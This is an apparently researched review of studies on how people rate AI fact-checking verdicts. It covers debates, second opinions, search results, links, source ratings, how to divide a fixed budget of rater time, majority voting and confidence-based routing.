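An opposing case can help people who would otherwise hear only one side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from an AI. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, the single adviser lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Raters who already have search results and quotations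 may have less to gain from a debate, and in Jain and colleagues' study they did worse with a one-turn debate.

Counter-evidence can also make raters less accurate when the AI is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people whether 20 film reviews, each 280 to 300 words long, were positive or negative. Everyone saw predictions from an AI that was right on 15 of the reviews. Three of the four groups also saw another crowdworker's one-word judgment, which matched the AI's prediction on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

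All three groups followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. In the group with 51% agreement, overreliance fell by 0.31 standard deviations and underreliance rose by 0.17, but the fall applied to only five reviews, while the rise applied to 15. The second opinion was one word long, so the raters presumably spent the extra time weighing it against the AI's prediction.

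A simple rule shows how selective counter-evidence has to be. Suppose a rater who would otherwise accept every verdict rejects one whenever an objection appears. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the chance of an objection when the AI is wrong, and b the chance of one when it is right. The rater gains (1 − p) × a from errors caught and loses p × b from correct verdicts rejected, so following objections pays only if:

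a / b > p / (1 − p)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, an objection justifies rejecting its verdict only if objections are more than four times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely, though a ratio of 1.9 is enough for a developer who considers a missed error ten times worse than a wrongly rejected verdict. If a system writes an opposing case for every claim, the ratio is 1, so the existence of a case is no evidence that the claim is wrong. Any benefit then depends on whether the rater can tell a strong case from a weak one.

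Showing the cases for and against a claim side by side can make it harder to judge which has more support. If nine studies support a claim and one contradicts it, a rater who sees one study from each side, in boxes of the same size, may think the evidence is evenly split. Si and colleagues' contrastive explanations had a similar flaw, because ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. A line giving the number of studies on each side would take a few seconds to read and would restore some of the missing information, as long as the AI had not chosen which studies to count.

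### Search results as counter-evidence

A web search can supply counter-evidence without anyone arguing a side. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of putting search results beside AI answers, with 560 participants. Each participant rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor error and three a major one. For a question about swallowing gum, for example, the minor error was the claim that gum can often block the intestines, and the major error was the claim that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

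One group saw only the answers. A second, "static" group also saw a screenshot of Google's top three results for the question. A third, "dynamic" group ran the search themselves, starting from a pre-filled query they could edit.

| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No search results | Static results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
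| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.2 to 0.4 points, and neither lowered the ratings of correct ones. This is better than what Lu and colleagues found with second opinions, probably because the search results conflicted mostly with the wrong answers. The results contained a correct answer for about 91% of questions in both groups. Where good information is scarce, searching can make people less accurate, as it did with the new false stories in Aslett and colleagues' experiment.

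The improvement was modest. Even with search results, people rated minor errors about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale's midpoint. The researchers did not report how long participants took, so any added time is unknown.

People who searched for themselves (the dynamic group) became more willing to believe correct answers, but people shown static results did not. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when an AI presents it in support of its own answer. The dynamic group was also more confident than the static group in its ratings of major errors, although it was no better at spotting them. Both groups with search results rated the AI system lower overall than the group without them (about 3.3 versus 3.55 out of 5). A developer who trains or selects systems on user approval would therefore have a reason to leave out the search results.

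People who are given a way to check information don't always check it independently. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while getting information from a chatbot. Some of those who trusted chatbots most accepted answers without checking them, or used the same chatbot to check them.

### Showing an objection only at certain moments

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested whether counter-evidence works better when people see it less often. Participants solved 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. The counter-evidence was a short text with one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

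When participants saw objections to the AI's answer only while their trust was above 8, overreliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23% and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only problems where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Showing the objections on every problem generally helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, highly trusting participants who always saw the objections did worse than those who never saw them. The researchers suggest that people look less closely at objections that are always there.

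A ten-second pause, with nothing extra to read, also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Some of the benefit of a counter-explanation may therefore come from making people stop and think.

This method would be hard to use with raters, who rarely learn the correct answer after each judgment. Srinivasan and Thomason also failed to predict trust accurately from people's behaviour, so a developer would have to keep asking raters how much they trust the AI. A developer could instead show an opposing case only when some of the AI's runs reached the opposite verdict. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong more often when its runs disagreed, so raters would at least see opposing cases more often when the AI was wrong.

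In a third experiment by Lu and colleagues, with 336 people, second opinions no longer added time when people could choose whether to ask for them. Among participants who asked at least once, and whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of whole groups, because it compares people who chose to ask with similar people who never had the option.

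### Added context

A longer excerpt changes a verdict only if the nearby text limits or reverses the quoted words. For example, the claim about wind turbines in *Show me the evidence* came from a meme that quoted a professor's remark about badly placed windmills as if it applied to all of them, and left out the contrast with good sites. An excerpt that includes the contrast contradicts the claim, which the shorter quote seemed to support.

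Nearby text can also show that a quotation is a slogan, a joke or an opinion the writer later rejects. But if a quotation states a plain fact, such as the number of Neptune's moons, the next paragraph usually adds only reading time.

The time raters spend on added context for each mistake they avoid depends on how rare misleading quotations are. Suppose one quotation in 20 is misleading out of context, and raters always notice the problem when they see the surrounding text. Another 150 words per quotation takes about 38 seconds to read, so raters would spend about 12 and a half minutes for each mistake they avoided. Adding 50 words would take about four minutes per mistake avoided, and would work as well whenever the missing qualification was in the next sentence. A whole article is more likely to contain the qualification, but raters are also more likely to give up on it. Full articles slightly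 lowered scores in Ruffo and Semeraro's experiment and raised them in Aslett and colleagues'.

A designer can instead link to the source, so that only raters who want the context have to read it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant was working out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and noticed only after reading a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

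The main experiment had 308 participants, who each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right on four of the eight, though participants did not know this. Its answer came alone, with an explanation of up to 180 words, with three web links, or with both. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

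| What participants saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Minutes, AI right | Minutes, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Adding sources to the bare answer raised accuracy by 6 points where Theta was right and by 10 where it was wrong. The 6-point rise was not significant, but the effect of sources on agreement with Theta differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points where Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 where it was wrong, so explanations would help overall only if the AI were right more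 than about 57% of the time. In Si and colleagues' data, the threshold for adding an explanation to passages was almost the same, 58%.

Links were also cheap. Including them in an explanation added 13 seconds when Theta was right and 23 when it was wrong. By a rough calculation, if the AI is wrong 22% of the time and a rater earns $14 an hour, links cost less than $5 for each additional mistake caught, compared with more than $20 for Si and colleagues' ten passages.

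The sources added little time, partly because participants usually didn't open them. Participants clicked on 318 of the 1,232 occasions when they had sources (26%), and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. Clicking took about an extra minute. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time and those who didn't 24.2%, though the clickers may have been more careful people anyway. Most clickers still got the question wrong, even though Kim and colleagues had found that the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

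More people seem to read the text when it opens inside the page, as it did in *Show me the evidence*. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), people interviewed about chatbots also preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts were less work to check. One of the eight interviewees said they would probably skip checking when in a rush.

Some of the context a rater needs is already in the AI's explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but also listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right 30.3% of the time with the contradictory explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones (p = 0.002). They averaged about 27% with no explanation,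 so the contradictions mostly undid the harm from a wrong explanation.

The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, software that highlighted contradictions would give raters almost nothing extra to read, though it would be less useful with models that rarely contradict themselves.

### Source ratings

People judging news often start with the publisher. When Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) asked participants in *Beyond Transparency* how they decide whether an article is reliable, about 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation or credibility, and about 16% mentioned checking facts.

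Participants rated news articles with the help of an AI fact-checker. One group of 133 saw only the AI's rating, a group of 140 also saw highlighted phrases and a readability score, and another group of 133 saw a written explanation. People found the AI easier to understand and more useful with either kind of explanation. Median accuracy was highest with the written explanation, but scores also varied more from person to person. The researchers conclude that explanations did not consistently improve performance and could make people overconfident.

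The new paper does not independently confirm the group's 2024 study, which also had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. *Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the research, lists the 2024 study among those the new paper incorporates.

When Schmitt and colleagues asked what else would help, people most often wanted more information about the source, including its name, publisher and trustworthiness, and a link to the original article. Many also wanted the publication date. These requests are odd because the interface, as the researchers describe it, already displayed each article's source and date. Participants may have overlooked these details or wanted help interpreting them. The date alone can determine the verdict. For example, a 2023 page that gives Neptune 14 moons was accurate then but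 would now support a false claim.

Participants in *Show me the evidence* judged documents without a named source by their format, language and especially their use of statistics. Some found a document more credible simply because it contained numbers. A source label could give raters a better cue than the presence of numbers.

The measured benefits of source information are small, however. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw icons for the sources under the answer, and some of these also saw a sentence about how far the sources agreed. Others saw a confidence level or nothing extra. The source and confidence indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect vanished once participants learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever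 they saw. The experiment measured impressions of accuracy and trust, and it used icons instead of reliability grades, so it gives little idea of how much an actual source rating would help a rater.

The main risk of source ratings is that a rater will rely on them instead of reading. Suppose half of 100 claims rest on publishers with a good rating, and 45 of those 50 are true. The other half rest on publishers with a poor rating, and 15 of those are true. A rater who looks only at the source rating will be right on 80 claims after a few seconds on each, and may well do better than a rater who reads. But this rater will accept all five false claims from well-rated publishers and reject all 15 true claims from poorly rated ones. Adding more raters won't fix these mistakes if they all rely on the same source ratings. In FakeNewsLab, showing source names led to errors of this kind on true stories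 from obscure websites.

People do treat links and citations as a substitute for what the sources say. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that links made an answer more credible. Links raised participants' confidence when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, as well as when it was right. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link made it seem as if the AI had done research. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but that trust was lower when people checked them.

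Labels may also dull people's reactions to bad reasoning, though the evidence is weak. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people read comments with and without fallacies, and some participants saw labels saying whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants who saw no label were slightly less confident about the fallacious comments than the sound ones (3.79 against 3.90). No labelled group showed a significant drop. But the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.109), so chance could explain the pattern.

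A label does not always override content. In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues described the second opinions as coming from either other people or another AI, and the description made no detectable difference. People may have ignored the label because it identified the source without indicating how reliable it was.

The table compares the three safeguards. It lists search results under counter-evidence and links under added context, although links also work as a sign of credibility.

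| Safeguard | Error caught | Added reading | Measured effect | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence | A one-sided selection of evidence | One word for a second opinion, three search results, or a second full fact-check | Debate: accuracy up 7 points on COVID-19 claims. Second opinions: no significant change. Search results: lower ratings for wrong answers only | Raters reject more correct verdicts, and a weak case can look as strong as a good one |
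| Added context | A quotation cut off from its qualification | A sentence, a linked page or a whole article. Links added 11 to 30 seconds per answer | Links: accuracy up 10 points where the AI was wrong and 6 where it was right. Full articles: a slight loss in one experiment and a gain in another | Most people never open links, but links raise confidence even in wrong answers |
| Source rating | An accurate quotation from an unreliable publisher | A word or an icon | Icons: small, temporary changes in impressions. Source names: help on some stories and harm on others | The label can replace reading, which hides errors by reputable publishers |

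## Dividing a fixed amount of rater time

Links, objections and source labels all take up raters' time. A developer could instead use that time to have one more person judge the claim, or to have someone look at a claim that nobody has checked, so a safeguard that makes raters more accurate can still be a poor use of their time.

### The attention budget

Suppose a developer has paid for T minutes of rating, its attention budget. For each claim, the developer decides whether people judge it at all, what material they see and how many of them judge it. The aim is to:

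maximise Σ sᵢ × A(mᵢ, nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ × t(mᵢ) ≤ T

Here sᵢ is the stakes of claim i, mᵢ is the material shown with it, nᵢ is the number of raters and t(mᵢ) is the time one rater needs with that material. A is the chance that the final verdict is right. If nobody judges a claim, the AI's verdict stands, so A is the AI's accuracy.

Each additional minute of rater time should go where it adds the most accuracy, weighted by stakes. For example, if an objection takes 30 seconds to read, five raters need 2.5 minutes in total to read it. Having two more raters read the passages would take about 5 minutes at the pace of Si and colleagues' raters. To be as good a use of time, the objection therefore has to raise accuracy at least half as much as the two extra raters would.

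The comparison uses two extra raters because one would not improve accuracy. An even-numbered panel can tie, and settling ties by coin toss makes a panel of six exactly as accurate as a panel of five. The first rater can reduce accuracy if that person is less accurate than the AI whose verdict they replace. A developer should therefore compare whole panels.

The time raters spend on a judgment is a poor guide to its accuracy. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.099) between how long a judgment took and whether it was right. Among raters who saw only an explanation, longer judgments tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.539), perhaps because hard claims take longer. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time did not consistently make raters more accurate.

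Giving every claim a little time also has a drawback. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In Naito's own model, review is meaningful only while the total time the items need stays within the time reviewers have. If the work grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, and Naito did not fit the model to data.

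### Five readers or thirteen

In Si and colleagues' study, raters with ten passages took 2.53 minutes per claim and were right 79% of the time when the AI was right and 54% when it was wrong. Raters with an explanation took 1.01 minutes and were right 87% and 35% of the time, respectively. The AI was right on 78% of the claims. With about 13 minutes of rater time per claim, for example, a developer could have either five people read passages or thirteen read explanations, and take the majority verdict.

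If each of five raters is right with probability q, and they judge independently, the majority is right with probability:

q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + 10q³(1 − q)²

For the passage readers, this gives 93.4% accuracy where the AI is right (q = 0.79) and 57.5% where it is wrong (q = 0.54). Overall accuracy is 0.78 × 93.4 + 0.22 × 57.5, or 85.5%.

With thirteen raters who read the explanations, at least seven have to be right for the majority to be right. The same kind of sum gives a 99.9% chance of this when the AI is right and 12.9% when it is wrong. The AI is right in 78% of cases, so overall accuracy is 0.78 × 99.9% + 0.22 × 12.9%, or 80.8%.

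| Minutes per claim | Passage readers | Majority right | Explanation readers | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 1 | 73.5% | 3 | 80.6% |
| About 7 | 3 | 81.4% | 7 | 81.8% |
| About 13 | 5 | 85.5% | 13 | 80.8% |

Explanations are better with 3 minutes of rater time per claim, explanations and passages are about equal with 7, and passages are better with 13. Beyond seven explanation readers, each extra pair of readers makes the majority slightly less accurate, because most explanation readers accept the AI's wrong verdicts. With ever more readers, the majority would reproduce the AI's verdicts, which are right 78% of the time without any raters.

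The value of adding an item also depends on panel size. Adding the explanation to the passages takes each rater about 12 more seconds and raises a single rater's expected accuracy from 73.5% to 77.3%. But in a panel of five, it lowers the majority's accuracy from 85.5% to 84.8%, because it also makes raters more likely to share the AI's mistakes.

With less time, the developer also has to consider leaving some claims to the AI. Suppose there are 100 claims and 300 minutes. Assigning three explanation readers to every claim would give about 80.6 correct verdicts. Assigning five passage readers to 24 claims and letting the AI decide the other 76 would give about 79.8. Checking more claims less thoroughly gives the better result here, but by less than one correct verdict.

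### How optimistic the sums are

These calculations make two false assumptions: that raters make their mistakes independently, and that every claim within each of the two groups is equally hard. If both held for Jain and colleagues' unaided raters, who were individually right 75.1% of the time, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. Majority votes were actually right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

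Differences in difficulty could explain most of the gap. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the sentences and 55% of the time on the hard half. Individual accuracy is still 75%, but the majority of five is right on 99.9% of the easy sentences and 59.3% of the hard ones, or 79.6% overall. Extra votes add little on easy sentences because a single rater is usually right, and little on hard ones because each vote is only slightly better than chance.

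Voting sometimes doesn't improve accuracy. On a set of deception questions called Web of Lies, Xu and colleagues found that individuals and majority votes were both right 73.3% of the time.

Voting gave Jain and colleagues' raters a little over a third of the gain expected if their errors were independent. If the same were true of Si and colleagues' raters, the votes of five passage readers and of thirteen explanation readers would both be about 78% accurate, no better than the AI alone. If raters in each group all made the same mistakes, voting would not help, and explanation readers would be slightly more accurate than passage readers (75.6% to 73.5%). The advantage of passages at 13 minutes is therefore a prediction of the model, and testing it would require an experiment in which several people judge each claim with each kind of material.

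Another reason to doubt the model is that it predicts 100% accuracy with enough passage readers. Each reader is right 54% of the time where the AI is wrong, so in the model the vote of a large enough group is almost always right. But for almost one claim in five, the ten passages lacked a sentence needed to settle it.

### Choosing which claims people see

A panel is much more useful on some claims than others. Using the model's figures, five passage readers raise accuracy by 57.5 points on a claim the AI got wrong, since the AI scores zero there. On a claim the AI got right, they lower it by 6.6 points. If e is the chance that the AI is wrong, the expected gain from the panel is:

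57.5 × e − 6.6 × (1 − e)

| Chance the AI is wrong | Expected gain from five passage readers |
|---|---|
| 5% | −3.4 points |
| 10% | About zero |
| 22% | +7.5 points |
| 40% | +19.0 points |

Higher stakes do not change the threshold at which the gain reaches zero. They make checking a claim more urgent if checking helps, but a panel that does worse than the AI on average will also do worse on an important claim. The threshold falls only if one kind of mistake matters more than the other. If missing an AI error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct verdict, the panel is worthwhile whenever the AI has more than about a 1% chance of being wrong.

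Confidence-based routing is a way to find the claims near the bottom of this table, and it can save a lot of rater time. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters worked at 25 sentences an hour, which implies that their ratings of all 1,918 sentences took about 420 hours in total. The majority vote from those ratings was less accurate than the AI. The ratings of the 280 least certain sentences took about 60 of those hours, or somewhat more if hard sentences take longer. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, those ratings were more accurate than the AI alone.

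Routing requires calibrated confidence scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of verdicts with 80% confidence are right. Without calibration, a developer cannot tell which claims lie above the break-even point. The scores also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right on 69% of questions and reports 69% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which questions to send to people.

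Shi and colleagues compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. Anthropic's Sonnet gave the right answer a higher confidence score 73% of the time, and Gemini did so 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rescaling the scores improved their overall calibration but did not necessarily make them better at finding errors. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence score and type of assistance, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the raters. The researchers chose those rules by their results on the test questions, so the rules' true performance is probably worse.

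Xu and colleagues' routing scheme gained only 0.4 points. Another problem was that GPT-5-mini was about 19 points more accurate than the majority of raters. Their schemes used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

Assistance can make routing worse by changing the raters' confidence. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who mostly reviewed answers that the AI had filled in were more confident than unaided raters. The routing scheme compared the raters' confidence with the AI's, so it chose the raters' answers more often. The combined system was 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters, though the difference could be due to chance.

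An AI's high confidence doesn't make its verdict safe to accept either. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a very cheap AI that labels texts for social scientists. The researchers wanted labels with at least 90% confidence to be right at least 85% of the time on a typical task, and to cover at least 15% of the texts. These labels were not accurate enough to accept unchecked, although the confidence scores still helped to rank the texts on most tasks.

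A developer therefore needs to set aside some rater time for a random sample of confident verdicts, because routing never sends those to people. The sample also supplies the pilot set that *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) requires in practice, in which each item has both the AI's report and a human-verified label. The paper's method decides when to consult the AI and when to go on to a person based on how often the AI gives each kind of report on items whose true label is known.

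### Two methods for allocating human labels

Human judgments can settle individual claims, and they can also help a developer estimate how often a model is wrong on each of several topics. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) derives how to divide human labels among such tasks when an AI has already made predictions for all of them.

They call a task difficult if people's answers vary a lot in ways that the AI's predictions don't track. Let A be this leftover variance, w the importance of the task, c the cost of a label and n the number of labels. The squared error of the estimate is about A/n, so one more label reduces it by about A/n². Time is well divided when every task offers the same weighted reduction per unit of cost, w × A/(c × n²). Solving for n gives:

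n is proportional to √(w × A / c)

A topic with four times the leftover variance should get twice as many labels, and so should a topic that matters four times as much. A topic whose labels cost four times as much should get half as many. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the basic rule in 1934. Because the developer doesn't know in advance how hard each task is, Ye and colleagues' method estimates this as labels come in. While it has few labels for a task, it assumes the task may be harder than it looks, so it doesn't abandon the task too early.

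In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the method's error was within 3.4% of what a perfect allocation would achieve, while the error from equal shares was 36.4% higher than a perfect allocation's. The method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than equal shares for the same accuracy. On a real survey of over 2,000 people, in which an AI predicted each person's answers to 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%. The hardest question had ten times the leftover variance of the easiest, but it should get only about three times as many labels because the best allocation is proportional to the square root of that variance.

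When the researchers made topics differ more in importance, difficulty and rating time, the method reduced error by up to 40% compared with dividing rater time equally. A developer whose topics are equally important, equally hard and take equally long to rate would gain almost nothing from the method and could skip it.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the price per human label above which combining a few human labels with many AI judgments is cheaper than using human labels alone. If checking the AI against people leaves at least as much uncertainty as the human labels alone would, the combination isn't worthwhile at any price.

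Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide raters' attention among aspects of a single item instead. In their example, peer review, they split the assessment of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and rigour of evidence. A cheap language model scores all ten, and people judge only a few. A statistical model then combines the scores to predict the paper's average rating.

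In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

(how strongly the person's view predicts the outcome)² × (variance in that view which the AI's score doesn't explain)

A developer doesn't need human ratings just because the AI's scores differ greatly from people's. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high but ranks papers as people do, the developer can subtract the two points. Human ratings are valuable when the AI gives nearly every paper the same score for rigour while people's scores vary widely, because the developer can then learn almost nothing from the AI's scores about which papers people consider more rigorous.

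On 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, predictions that used human judgments on three aspects were almost as accurate as predictions that used all ten, with mean error within 0.013 points. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much people and the AI disagreed, worked substantially worse. The best three aspects were the same for every paper.

Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human scores from existing reviews. The reviewers had considered the whole paper, so none of them judged only three aspects, and Tan and colleagues say their error figures are probably optimistic. A reviewer may also have to read most of a paper to judge the rigour of its evidence, so skipping seven of the ten aspects may not save 70% of the time.

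Similarly, a rater could check one part of a compound claim, such as the number of Neptune's moons, and leave the AI to confirm which spacecraft have visited the planet. Tan and colleagues' rule can only choose among aspects that someone has already listed. Xu and colleagues' smaller questions had a similar limit, and missed deception because none of them covered it.

### Errors that more evidence would not fix

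Before spending rater time on more evidence, a developer should find out whether missing evidence is the problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) traced the mistakes of an automated fact-checker. One part of the system searches for passages and selects up to eight. A small language model then reads them and gives a verdict, which rules can replace with "not enough information".

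The researchers used 293 claims, mostly about facts in Wikipedia, with some real claims from public debate. In the first test, the system searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had already selected. It made 62 mistakes on claims that had this reference evidence, and in 56 of them the model had been given all of it. Two more happened because the selection step dropped some of the evidence, and the other four were technical failures. More elaborate search methods made two to nine times as many calls to the model and brought no consistent improvement.

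In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" to a claim that the complete evidence settled. The model itself gave this answer in 15 of them. For example, it did not divide one number by another to check a percentage, or conclude that a film described as science fiction was not a horror film. In the other 18, the rules had overturned a definite verdict. One rule, a safeguard for claims about what somebody said, looked for words such as "said" or "declared". It treated the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" as a quotation because it misclassified "states" as a verb. On the real-world claims, the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

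Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with about 20 million Wikipedia passages and large archives of web pages. Almost all of the loss on Wikipedia claims came from the 65 that the evidence could not settle. The fact-checker got 49 of these right with the small collections, most of which had nothing on the subject, but only 14 with the full ones. Once it found related passages, it usually judged the claim true or false.

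The judge in this study was a small AI model (9 billion parameters), so the proportions may not apply to people. But a rough calculation from Si and colleagues' data suggests a similar pattern for human raters. Their ten passages contained every sentence needed to check 81.5% of the claims, and raters who saw the passages were wrong 27% of the time. If raters guessed on the claims with missing evidence, those claims account for about 9 of the 27 percentage points, and the other 18 came from claims with complete evidence, though it was often in a passage that raters had to click to open. Searching for more passages would not have prevented those 18 points of error, but showing raters the decisive sentence might have.

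### Four ways to ration reading

The order in which material appears, and the conditions under which it appears, can also save time. Designers have proposed at least four arrangements.

Raters could read the quotations first and see the AI's verdict only afterwards. Jain and colleagues tested quotations with no verdict, which helped newcomers without detectable harm, but that result doesn't show what happens when a verdict follows. Raters who have formed a view from the quotations might resist a wrong verdict, or they might abandon their view for it. If the developer already has the AI's verdict and can combine it with the raters' votes later, raters may not need to see it.

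**An initial judgment before AI advice.** Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos proposed in 2021 that making people think before they see AI advice can reduce overreliance on it. They called such methods cognitive forcing functions. Jain and colleagues cite their work in support of asking for an initial decision. Shi and colleagues, whose assistance made raters repeat the AI's errors, suggest testing the same step on safety tasks in future work.

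Asking raters for an initial judgment before they see the AI's case takes time on every claim. If it doubled the time each passage reader needed, a 13-minute panel would shrink from five people to two or three, and by the calculation above its accuracy would fall by at least 4 points. But it also gives the developer votes that the AI has not influenced, which keeps raters' mistakes more independent. A developer could count those votes and show the AI's case only to raters who disagree with the AI. Raters who agree with it would have less to read, but this would miss any mistake they share with the AI.

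*EduPanel* (2026) shows how a developer could measure the effect. Twelve experts at universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos on ten dimensions without seeing the AI's scores, then scored them again with the AI's scores in view. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted. Comparing each expert's two scores shows who caught an error, who adopted one, and who had already made the same mistake alone.

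**Detail on request** gives raters a short version and lets them open the rest if they want it. Material that nobody opens takes almost no rater time, but it doesn't help raters catch errors. Kim and colleagues provided web links this way, and most people never opened them. Lu and colleagues did the same with optional second opinions. Jain and colleagues put drop-down menus in every version of their assistant, so their study did not measure what the menus contributed.

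**Safeguards only on doubtful or important claims.** Si and colleagues suggested showing raters an explanation when it is likely to be right and passages when it is likely to be wrong. Their figures imply that, with a signal that perfectly predicted which explanations were right, a single rater would be 79.7% accurate, taking 1.3 minutes per claim, compared with 75.6% accurate with explanations alone. But a developer with such a signal could reverse the AI's wrong verdicts and would not need raters. Using a realistic signal, Jain and colleagues varied the kind of help raters got with the AI's confidence. This did no better than a single kind of help combined with routing.

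Srinivasan and Thomason's objections appeared only when people trusted the AI highly. They are better evidence for the selective approach, though the method would be hard to use with raters.

| Design | Extra time | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the verdict | Little | Quotations without a verdict, but not a verdict that follows them |
| Initial judgment before AI advice | One more judgment per claim | Reduced overreliance in earlier work on AI advice. Shi and colleagues propose testing it on safety tasks |
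| Detail on request | Only what raters open | Optional links and second opinions. Jain and colleagues did not compare versions with and without menus |
| Safeguards on doubtful claims | Only on those claims | Objections timed by trust helped. Help varied by AI confidence did not beat a single kind |
| Safeguards on high-stakes claims | Only on those claims | No experiment described here varied safeguards by stakes |
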